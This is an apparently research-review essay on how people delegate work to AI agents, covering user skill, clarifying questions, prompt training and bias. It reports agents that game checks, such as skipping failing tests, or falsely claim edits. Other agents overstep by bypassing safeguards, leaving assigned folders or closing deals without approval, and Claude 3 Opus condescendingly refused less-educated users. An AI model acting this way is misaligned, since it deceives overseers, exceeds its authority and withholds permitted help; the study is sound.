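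Basic skills may make people more willing to change the AI's work without ensuring that the changes improve it. Luck may also have contributed, since people who landed above or below the baseline by chance would have similar skills. A second set of tasks would show whether the same people beat the baseline again. Hindsight could also have biased the descriptions of behaviour, because a criticism is easier to call irrelevant once the work has scored badly.

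The two studies measured expertise differently, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Anthropic's conclusion about domain expertise. Anthropic inferred expertise from how people directed the agent, while the Texas researchers measured domain knowledge separately from how people worked with AI. Both findings make sense if knowledge helps only when people use it in their instructions and checks. The junior employees of one firm also probably differ less in what they know than Claude Code's users do, so knowledge would explain less of the variation in their results.

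*Behaviors Behind High‑Impact AI Use*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an earlier analysis by the university and KPMG of 1.4 million workplace interactions with AI. Only about 5 percent of users consistently used AI in sophisticated ways, and they were not the heaviest users or the most technically skilled, the trade publication Reworked reports. Sophisticated use was more common among managers and above than among junior staff, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. This agrees with the managers' high success rate in Claude Code. But sophistication here describes how people used the AI, not how good their work was. Firms also presumably promote people who were already good at explaining what they want.

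### What users complain about

Users' complaints describe failures that a company's transcripts may not show, such as a false claim that the user discovered a week later. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for accounts of agents doing a job in a way the user hadn't expected. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 kinds.

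Mittal and colleagues' definitions allow a rough division of the blame between users and agents, based on how much a better instruction could have helped, though the researchers don't make this division themselves. The percentages below are sums of their figures for each kind of failure.

| What the agent did | Share of failures | What a better instruction could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Took on extra work, acted without asking, used helper agents needlessly, made an unsuitable plan, met only the letter of the request or stopped too early | 20.5% | Prevented many of them |
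| Kept running without progress, or used far more time or money than the job deserved | 24.5% | Limited the cost, by setting a budget or a stopping rule |
| Broke an explicit instruction, departed from the expected procedure, left its assigned role, bypassed a safeguard or asked needless questions | 27.9% | Little, because the user had usually set the rule or approved the plan |
| Gave a false account of its work, files, tools or sources, or was overconfident, flattering or too agreeable | 24.1% | Little |
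| Leaked information, or failed to adapt when circumstances changed | 3.0% | Little |

By this count, a better instruction might have prevented about a fifth of the failures and made another quarter less serious. The other 55 percent were mostly the agent's fault. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. A sentence explaining that the aim was working software might have prevented that. Another user's agent reported updating three files that it had never changed. No wording would have stopped this, but looking at the files revealed the problem. Delegation skill therefore matters in more cases than those in the first two rows, because it includes checking the work, which can catch failures that better instructions can't prevent.

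Some kinds of failure don't fit neatly into one row. The first row includes failures that were the agent's fault. In one scenario based on these posts, for example, the user told an agent to work in only one folder, but it went into others. The third row includes agents that skipped steps the user expected but may never have mentioned. Moving all departures from the expected procedure into the first row would raise its share from 20.5 to 32 percent.

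The selection of posts also favours failures blamed on the agent. Mittal and colleagues told the language model to treat the agent, never the user, as the subject of a failure and to leave out ambiguous cases. The data would probably not include somebody who wrote "I forgot to tell it which folder", or anybody who never noticed that something had gone wrong. We can't work out from these figures what share of all failures comes from poor instructions.

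Over the 18 months, the share of failures in which the agent ignored instructions, departed from the expected procedure or planned badly fell from 31 to 21 percent, while the share in which it wasted time and money or stopped too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and people responded by giving them bigger jobs. If so, it has become more important to include budgets and stopping rules in instructions. But these are shares of a total, so a drop in one kind of failure raises the shares of the others even if they are no more common than before.

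### What users remember and what they do about it

Reddit users tend to post about whatever annoyed or surprised them, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. They first asked each person to recall a time an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Each participant then read descriptions of five of the study's 23 types of failure, with an example of each, and said which they had experienced.

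People recalled many more failures when shown examples. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the survey had mentioned it unprompted. The number of people who recognised a kind of failure from an example had no clear relation to how often people recalled it unprompted or how often it appeared on Reddit. With only 23 kinds of failure and at most 17 people rating each, a moderate relation could have gone undetected. Even so, the percentages from Reddit are a poor guide to how often each failure happens.

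Participants expected more serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds of failure). People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than people who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. This may be partly because people could only report failures they had noticed, and because a survey of frequent users would leave out anyone who had stopped using agents after a failure.

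When Mittal and colleagues asked people what they would do differently in future, the most common answer was to change the instructions, at 36 percent of the proposed remedies. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions if it had overstepped, and to check its work themselves if it had given a false report. One participant whose agent had made unwanted changes discarded them all and did the repair by hand. They then started writing explicit limits into each request and reviewing the actual changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. This is delegation skill learned through experience, though the survey didn't test whether such habits prevented later failures.

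### Approval that people want but don't ask for

Some complaints concern agents that did exactly what their users had told them. 20 students objected that an agent sent an email without a confirmation step, although their task required it to send the email. *Assistant or Actor?* calls their reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without further authorisation rather than regret about a mistake. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but thought it should have waited for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out.

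Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the four other tasks. The lowest average was for checking which version of an assignment to submit, which the researchers had considered the task with the highest stakes. In that task the agent only gave advice, and the student could verify it before submitting anything. The researchers conclude that people want control over actions that they can't undo and that other people will see, and that high stakes alone don't make people want control.

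The study's design allows other explanations. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the only one that reached another person. The students also rated the email as the least successful result (3.70, compared with 4.30 or more for the others), so their lower trust in the agent on that task may partly reflect a mediocre email. The email's quality less easily explains the demand for approval. Adding "show me the draft first" to the request would probably have satisfied most of them, since 18 of the 20 wanted a preview.

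People rarely mention such a condition in advance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and physical health, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Those who wanted it to do any of a task then described in their own words how it should go about it.

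These descriptions resemble short prompts, so they give some idea of what ordinary people include in an instruction without guidance. Wheeler and colleagues counted how many descriptions mentioned each of eight things, and one description could mention several.

| What the description included | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Help, suggestions or working together | 66.2% |
| Carrying out the task or producing the result | 48.0% |
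| The form of the result or of the interaction | 34.4% |
| Accuracy or safety | 17.2% |
| Adapting to the person's preferences or situation | 16.4% |
| Continuing to monitor or remind | 13.4% |
| The person's right to review, approve or decide | 8.8% |
| Sources, reasons or proof that the work was done | 3.3% |

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while the person stays involved, supervises or has the final say. Their counts are stronger evidence that people want to share the work than that they want to supervise it or have the final say. Two thirds of the descriptions asked for help or collaboration, but fewer than one in eleven explicitly kept the right to review or decide.

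The respondents outside the 8.8 percent would not necessarily have been happy with an agent that never asked. Someone who wants help finding a recipe has nothing to approve, and someone who asks for suggestions may assume they will make the decision. The respondents were also describing an imaginary system and had no reason to be thorough. But when a request doesn't mention approval, an agent can't tell whether the person doesn't want to be asked or assumed that it would ask.

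Respondents wanted AI to do more in communication and travel than in physical health, mental health or professional work. They also wanted it to do more of a task if they trusted it, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task. Despite respondents' relative willingness to delegate communication, sending an email was the task the students most regretted delegating.

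## Trials of training people and of assistants that fill the gaps

The students who regretted letting an agent send an email could have learned to ask for a draft first, or the agent could have offered one without being asked. Researchers have tried both training people to delegate and having assistants compensate for poor delegation, but mostly in separate studies that measured success in different ways.

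### Teaching people to state requirements

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 30 novices had to prompt an AI to reproduce existing applications. A participant might read conversations with a travel adviser and write a prompt to recreate the adviser, or play an unusual version of tic-tac-toe and describe it well enough for GPT-4o to program it. Half of the score was the share of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly, and the other half was the share of the desired features that appeared in GPT-4o's output.

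Fifteen of the novices spent 40 minutes on training only in describing requirements. They described a version of Tetris and an email proofreader while a chatbot hinted at whatever they had missed or got wrong, for example by asking what was on top of the board. If a description was vague, the software could show them a game based on a deliberate misreading of it. Someone who wrote only that keys should move the pieces might see pieces moving upwards. The other 15 watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on prompting and then practised on the same two tasks with ChatGPT.

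On new applications of the same kinds, the trained group's average score rose by 19.1 points, to 40.9 percent, while the control group's rose by 0.7 points. Trained participants left out 3.2 requirements on average, down from 5.6, but the number they got wrong rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

Half of the score measured the share of requirements people stated, which the trained group had practised. The other half, the share of features that GPT-4o delivered, is therefore the better test. It rose by 12.7 points, about half as much as the share of requirements stated. When Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a stronger model, the trained group's overall gain grew to 23 points and the control group's to only 2. The stronger model carried out more of what people asked for, so stating requirements improved the results more.

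The test came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the skill lasted. Participants also had the finished application in front of them. The nursery owner has no finished database and must first work out what it should look like, which participants did not practise in this training.

### How long the gains last

In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned all 1,024 students in a programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four versions of a lesson on getting an AI to teach them instead of giving them the answer. They tested the students again after about six weeks, and the analysis covers the 431 who completed every stage. Research assistants scored the students' prompts for six components, including the student's level, the relevant code and limits on what the AI should reveal. Before the lesson, the average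 score was about 24 percent.

| Version of the lesson | Median time | Gain straight afterwards | Gain about six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points |
| Comic strips with example prompts | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
| Choosing each part of a prompt from three options | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing each part, then writing it and getting feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

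Every group had some kind of lesson, so the safest measure of an effect is how much better each group did than the reminder group. Students who had the longest version led by 43 points at first and by 18 points six weeks later. The later test was harder, which may explain some of the drop. It was a single question on paper at the end of the final exam, about a topic the course had not covered. Students who had only read the comics still led by 9 points on that test, half the lead of the longest version, though reading the comics took about a twelfth of the time.

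Some gains lasted, but not in the skills a delegator would most want. Students' descriptions of the problem and of their own difficulty earned more than half marks before the lesson and were no better six weeks after it. Their limits on what the AI should reveal, the component most like a constraint, improved at first but then declined substantially.

Final exam marks averaged between 67 and 71 percent in the four groups, with no significant difference. The data rule out a large effect but not one of a few points. Exam marks measure learning, but a delegator wants finished work and may not care about learning from it. The trial doesn't show whether better prompts produce better work, because Xiao and colleagues scored the prompts but not what an AI produced from them.

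Training also did not make people's scores more alike. Six weeks later, the standard deviation of scores was 20 points among students who had practised writing prompts and 14 among those who had read the reminder. In the trial by Ma and colleagues, the trained group's standard deviation rose from 14.6 to 18.4. Scores that start near the bottom of the scale have little room to differ, so almost any lesson that works will spread them out at first. Still, an employer who trains everybody should expect the average to improve without the gap between people shrinking.

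Concept maps, which lay out how the ideas in a subject connect, did reduce the variation in people's results in a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026). Participants studied a technical subject on their own, with either traditional materials or a language model. Their ability to draw out, filter and verify the model's output predicted how much they improved, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan recommend that firms combine short training with simple standard procedures.

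The control group in the trial by Ma and colleagues barely improved with unguided practice. If practice explains the link between experience and skill in CollabSkill, the effect probably takes much longer than 40 minutes to appear.

### What an assistant can do about a gap

An assistant that receives "Clean up our customer database" first has to notice that the request leaves something out. It can then look for the missing details in the files or in its memory of the owner's earlier jobs, ask the owner, rewrite the request in more detail, or show a plan and wait for approval.

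These methods fail in different ways. A search finds only what somebody has recorded, and a rewrite fills gaps with whatever is typical. A plan helps only if the user spots the bad step, and in the experiment by He and colleagues, most people who reviewed flawed plans trusted those plans. A clarifying question goes to the one person who may know the answer, so researchers have put a lot of work into testing whether agents ask the right questions.

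### What the answers are worth

An agent that can ask questions may still fail to fill the gaps in a request, either because the answers don't help or because it doesn't realize it should ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested these two causes separately. They took 500 software problems with complete descriptions and had GPT-4o write a shorter, vaguer version of each. To measure how much answers help, they gave the agent the short version and required it to question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, which had the full description.

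The answers let the agents solve up to 74 percent more problems, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own. The last two figures overstate how much the questions helped, because the agents would have solved some of the problems from the short version alone.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measure with newer models. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent can ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then must build the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every test. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the jobs without asking questions, 49 percent after questioning the client and 75 percent when it had the full requirements from the start. For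 GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5, 39 and 71 percent. Asking questions therefore closed 62 percent of the gap between the first and last figures for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash.

Agents also misunderstood some of what the client told them. When Li and colleagues quizzed them afterwards, the agents gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed 67 percent of the jobs after asking questions.

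Unlike most real clients, the simulated client had the complete requirements before the first question. In the original Upwork conversations, about 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may not have thought of the rest until they saw part of the work, in which case no question at the start would have revealed them.

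### Noticing that something is missing

Li and colleagues told their agents to clarify the requirements, so SWE-Clar doesn't test whether an agent would ask without being told to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the full or the short description and let them decide whether to ask questions. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

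| Model | Encouragement to ask | Failed to ask when the description was incomplete | Asked when the description was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weak | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Weak | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

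Strong encouragement made Llama ask nearly everybody, whether or not anything was missing. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts.

Half of the descriptions in this test were incomplete. If only 10 out of 100 requests were incomplete, Sonnet 3.5 with strong encouragement would question nine of the people who had left something out and 32 of those who hadn't. Sonnet 4 would question eight and three, respectively. The same assistant could therefore help people who write careless prompts but annoy those who write careful ones.

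Agents may also find a gap only after they have started work. The nursery's agent can't know that couples share email addresses until it has looked at the records. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks designed around such gaps, half of them database queries and half software repairs. Each task contained three to five planted gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it answered only those that addressed one of the gaps. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows the results for the database queries.

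| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4 percent of the software repair tasks when it had to decide whether to ask. On the database tasks, agents did better than they did with no chance to ask, but far worse than SWE-Clar's agents did when instructed to ask. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the difference isn't all due to noticing when to ask.

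HiL-Bench is also a harsh test, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing, and missing one was enough to fail the task. In ordinary work, many omissions do no harm because the model guesses right, as Yang and colleagues found when they removed requirements from prompts.

By this measure, 45 to 64 percent of the questions on database queries and nearly three quarters of Opus 4.6's questions on software repairs were unnecessary. The true shares are probably lower, because the simulated human dismissed every question that didn't match a planted gap, even if a real client would have found it sensible.

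Opus 4.6 didn't always ask a question when it noticed a gap. In 45 percent of its failures to stay aligned with the request, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

The habit of asking about gaps seems to respond to training. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model then asked better questions and passed more of the tasks it had not seen. Training on database queries also helped with software repairs, and vice versa. Everyone who uses a model benefits from its training, so this approach could help people who would never take a course on prompting.

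### Choosing questions, searching and rewriting

Agents waste the principal's time when they ask needless questions or questions the principal can't answer. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Sonnet 4 asked an average of four questions and Qwen 3 Coder asked six, but they obtained about the same amount of information. Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user would not have known.

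Searching can replace some questions, but it can be expensive. When Sonnet 4 had only the short description and nobody to ask, it explored the code so extensively that Vijayvargiya and colleagues could afford to test it on only 100 of the 500 problems. Qwen 3 Coder seems to have filled gaps from what it already knew, and its guesses were sometimes right. It probably helped that the problems come from well-known public projects. A model can't have read about the nursery's customers in this way. Memory of earlier jobs might supply such facts, but these benchmarks don't test this because every task starts afresh.

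Rewriting a prompt automatically is easy and requires no work from the user. Ma and colleagues ran their participants' prompts through a popular rewriting tool, Prompt Maker. The control group's final prompts, once rewritten, scored 7.3 points higher than the group's original prompts from before training, well below the trained group's gain of 19.1. The tool added some predictable requirements, such as a message for a tied game. But it never added "cross out the winning cells" to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it, and it changed lettered lists to numbered ones for four of the five people who had asked for letters. Automatic rewriting did similar harm in the picture-copying experiment by Jahani and colleagues.

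Rewriting a request can also hide missing information. Richter and colleagues tested two programs that search for better-performing prompts on arithmetic problems with a fact removed. With the original requests, GPT-4.1-mini correctly declined to answer 95 percent of the time. One of the programs cut that to 16 percent, while correct answers stayed at about 1 percent, so users would usually get a wrong answer instead of learning that the question was incomplete.

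### Learning from finished work what people leave out

Richter and colleagues propose AGOPS, a method that uses completed tasks to generate a checklist of what a prompt for a particular kind of task should include. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, and the finished program keeps the remaining items in their original order. The order probably mattered, although the request didn't mention it.

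AGOPS starts with a rough guideline and improves it in a loop:

1. A language model that plays the user receives the guideline, an incomplete request and the correct answer, and writes a fuller prompt.
2. Another model sees only that prompt and attempts the task.
3. A program scores the attempt.
4. A search procedure revises the guideline in the light of the scores, and the loop begins again.

The guideline for short programs is that users should state, among other things, whether a function changes its input and how it should handle boundary values.

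The simulated user could cheat by copying the answer into the prompt. To prevent this, AGOPS breaks the texts into six-character sequences and calculates

leakage = (answer sequences in the new prompt but not in the request) / (answer sequences not in the request)

It rejects any prompt whose leakage exceeds a set limit, though this won't catch an answer that has been reworded. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini was right on new tasks.

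| Type of task | Incomplete request | Simulated user without a guideline | Simulated user with the guideline | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24.8% | 54.6% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| School arithmetic | 1.1% | 8.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Medical questions | 87.7% | 74.9% | 90.4% | 98.6% |
| Short programs | 33.9% | 49.7% | 87.6% | 77.0% |

Richter and colleagues report that users who follow the guidelines gain an average of between 15.5 percent, on the medical questions, and 81.7 percent, on the arithmetic. These figures are percentage-point differences between the two columns for simulated users. With Qwen3 32B, the gains were between 10 and 71 points.

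The users in these tests were simulated and had access to the answers. Richter and colleagues call the results an upper bound because a real user doesn't have the answer and may not follow the guideline closely. The 82-point gain on arithmetic came mostly from a simulated user that could work out the missing number from the answer, and a reminder to include that number wouldn't help a person who doesn't know it.

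The medical gain is smaller when guided requests are compared with the originals instead of with unguided rewrites, because the simulated user made the requests worse when it rewrote them without a guideline. Against the originals, the guideline improved accuracy by only 2.7 points. On the short programs, guided prompts did better than the complete requests, which Richter and colleagues attribute to gaps in the benchmark's descriptions. Leaked answers could produce the same pattern, and the researchers' main test for leaks covered only the other three types of task.

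The model can also use the guideline to check each request and ask for whatever is missing. After up to ten exchanges with a simulated user, this raised success by about 33 points on the short programs and 14 on the arithmetic.

AGOPS needs a set of completed examples and an automatic way to score new attempts. The nursery owner, who cleans up the database once in fifteen years, has neither. A company that sells database software might have both and could build the checklist into its assistant.

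### Which parts of delegating each remedy reaches

Training and clarifying questions both help people convey what they want, but the results don't show which helps more, because the training trials used real novices while the tests of questions used simulated users who knew every answer and never lost patience. Ma and colleagues compared training with a rewriting tool on the same tasks and found that training worked better, but the tool couldn't ask clarifying questions.

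Missing constraints are harder to fill in, because an agent can often finish the task without having a reason to ask about them. By the AM-Bench estimates, answering agents' questions would help much less with missing constraints than with a missing goal. Training people to state constraints may not help for long either, judging by the decline in the limits the Toronto students set on the AI.

A checklist looks more promising for constraints, because it covers the same points for everybody and doesn't depend on the agent or the principal noticing an omission. A checklist for database work could include what the agent must not delete and whom it must not contact. The interview in Project Deal may have helped for the same reason.

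None of these trials tested whether a remedy helps people decide what they want. The novices had a finished application to copy, and the simulated users had a complete description or a correct answer.

### Whether either remedy improves checking

The trial by Ma and colleagues included a small test of how participants checked AI output. At the end, participants ran one of their prompts in ChatGPT, read the output and had the chance to revise the prompt. Eight of the 15 trained participants changed a requirement, and seven of those eight at least partly improved the prompt. In the control group, only two of 15 changed a requirement, and most of the others edited the wording or changed nothing. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

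These participants could compare the output with examples of what it should look like, which makes checking much easier than usual. Even so, many never tried a tied game, so they didn't discover that their prompt didn't cover ties. Ma and colleagues conclude that people need further training in how to test the output.

The six components that the Toronto students learned don't include checking the AI's answer. Anand and Idan count checking as part of the competence that predicted improvement, but that association doesn't show that a lesson would make people better at checking.

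The tests of clarifying questions don't measure how well the principal checks the work, because a program decides whether it is right. Good questions might even reduce checking, since someone who has just answered ten sensible questions may expect few mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the finished work, such as a father and son merged into one person, and counting how many each group of users catches.

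## Whether assistants should make up for unskilled principals

An assistant that receives an incomplete request can guess, ask or stop. Each option has a drawback for someone, so refusing to make up for a principal's lack of skill is not neutral.

### Who loses when nobody helps

The main argument for making up for unskilled principals is fairness. If instructions affect prices as much as they did in the used-car market, people with little skill at instructing agents will get worse terms whenever their agents bargain. They may not complain, because people in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker model represented them.

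Making up for weak instructions would reduce inequality only if the people who write them also tend to be worse off in other ways. The best evidence of some overlap concerns language. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant running GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers had a language model reword requests in different styles and used a program to add grammatical features of four varieties of English. Names, numbers and dates stayed the same, and another model checked that each new version still asked for the same thing. The table shows the assistant's success rate with the original wording and how many percentage points it changed with eight of the variants.

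| Wording of the request | Questions about emails | Conversations that need actions | Workplace email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
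| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Casual wording made no clear difference, and the Nigerian and Black South African versions clearly lowered success only on the questions. Chen and colleagues made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two of the smaller effects are probably due to chance, though the 22-point drop for indirect requests is very unlikely to be.

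When requests were indirect or formal, the agents failed mainly by leaving out actions that the task required. An agent might reasonably hold back when a request is indirect, because the person only hints at what they want or expresses doubt. The scoring gave credit only for completed actions, so an agent that replied with a sensible question would have failed. But a formal request makes clear that the person wants the agent to act, and formal requests hurt performance at least as much as indirect ones on the workplace tasks.

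*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar gap among real users in the United States. Agents succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, and the gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The users wrote their own messages, so the gap may reflect differences in what they told the agent as well as how they phrased it.

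In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models Chinese users' writing requests, translated into English with varying fluency. A judge model scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on five aspects of fluency and each response from 1 to 5 on quality. Each additional point on an aspect of fluency was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. At that rate, going from 1 to 4 on the most influential aspect would correspond to a gain of about 0.42 points, as much as using a model a hundred times larger. However, one of the two most influential aspects was content, which includes how fully the writer develops an idea, so a prompt that scores badly on it may just give the model less information.

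Serving these users better does not always mean making up for a lack of skill. The requests in Chen and colleagues' study contained everything the agent needed, and understanding them is part of its job. Even someone who thinks careless people should live with the results of their vague instructions has no reason to accept worse service for a person who writes formally or speaks Indian English.

When a request leaves something out, the agent is often the first able to notice. The nursery's agent can come across in the records the couples who share an email address, while the owner would have to remember them unprompted.

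### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

An assistant needs some idea of a user's weaknesses to compensate for them, but having that idea can lead it to treat the user worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user in front of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was the same for every user.

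GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B all answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when the user seemed less educated or was not a native English speaker. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy clearly fell for less educated users, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and were also not native speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11 percent of these users' questions, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

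Some refusals look like misguided attempts to protect the user. Claude told one user that the terminology seemed outside their experience of life in a small village, and that it didn't want to mislead them by guessing. Kabbara told MIT News that training may encourage models to withhold information from certain users to avoid misinforming them, even though the models give other users the correct answer.

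These results may exaggerate what happened in normal use even in 2024. People rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models and found that highly explicit statements led to stronger bias than subtler cues. It did not test education, but a biography that states a user's lack of schooling is also a highly explicit cue.

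Later models also seem less affected by who is asking. In *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on factual questions depended less on the user's biography for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 than for the older Claude 3 Sonnet. But on a set of advanced science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still right less often when the biography suggested a basic reading level (48.5 percent) than when there was no biography (54.7 percent). Lower professional standing had no consistent effect, and the model sometimes answered a school pupil more accurately than an expert.

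Assistants with a memory may collect such details without anyone writing a biography. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) stored user profiles in the memory of 15 models and tested their understanding of emotions. The profiles significantly changed 11 models' performance, and several strong models performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers. Versions that reason before answering showed less bias.

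Current models may not treat people as Claude 3 Opus did, but the results for GPT-5.6 Terra show that a 2026 model can still serve people worse because of how they write. An assistant would avoid part of this danger by responding to what a request leaves out and ignoring signs of the person's ability.

### When help takes over

When an assistant guesses what its principal wants, it can replace the principal's goal with somebody else's. Usually it will be the goal of a typical user, as when automatic rewriting added details to people's picture prompts. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry that an agent may instead serve "shadow principals", such as model providers and advertisers, while it appears to serve the user. If someone types only "book me a hotel", an agent could pick one that pays its provider a commission,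 and the choice would look like any other guess. Stocker and Lehr expect less sophisticated users to be more exposed to this, and those users are also the ones who most need an assistant to fill gaps.

Guesses based on a person's own history can go wrong too. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 wrote itself a note after a user told it to prioritize speed "here", meaning in that job. In later tasks, the note raised the model's rate of unsafe actions by 12 to 22 percentage points in all four comparisons. When the model had the earlier session's transcript instead, the rate stayed close to its level with no memory. The harm seems to have come from turning a remark about one job into a general preference.

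Models will get better at guessing what people want, but they still do much worse when they have to guess than when they are told. Six phone-operating agents in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) completed 59.3 percent of tasks with explicit instructions and 40.7 percent with implicit ones. Success rates also varied between simulated users, by up to 13.6 points on tasks that involved the users' own records.

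The best reply is that these are problems with silent guessing, and an assistant can make up for a principal's lack of skill without guessing silently. It can ask, or state its assumption where the principal will see it. Stating an assumption protects the principal less than asking does, because many people don't read an agent's report closely, but it gives them something to correct.

A related worry is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Suppose an owner tells an agent to delete old customer records, and it archives them instead because it thinks the owner will regret the deletion. That is paternalistic, but archiving them would not be if the owner had never said what to do with them. An agent can therefore compensate for an unskilled principal without being paternalistic if it decides only what the request leaves open. If it thinks an explicit instruction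 is a mistake, it can object once and then follow the principal's decision. Questions can also become overbearing, so a principal should be able to tell the agent to use its own judgement. But never asking would ignore the many people who want to share the work with an AI, some of whom also want to make the final decision.

When an agent makes up for a vague instruction, it also becomes harder to say who is to blame for a mistake. If the agent guesses that "old" means two years and archives a customer who was about to order fifty fruit trees, the owner can blame the agent, and the agent's developer can blame the instruction. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already divides responsibility according to the authority the principal has granted. A human agent may take binding steps only within that authority and must ask before exceeding it.

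*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns this and other legal duties into a test of negotiating agents. The principal sets a price that the agent may accept alone (say, $120 for a bicycle) and a lower one that it must never go below (say, $90), and the agent has to ask about anything in between. Across 17 open-weight models, 48 percent of the agreements breached at least one duty, such as staying within the principal's limits or keeping the principal's secrets. The models made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of episodes. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. A simple program written with knowledge of how the test worked handled 92 percent of the scenarios correctly, so the duties were possible to follow.

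An agent's question can make responsibility clearer, because the answer records what the principal decided, but only if the principal understands the question. A business owner who clicks "yes" when asked about "fuzzy matching at a 0.85 threshold" is recorded as making a decision that the agent actually made. Asking "Do couples who share an email address count as one customer?" lets the owner make the decision.

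### Whether people stop learning to specify

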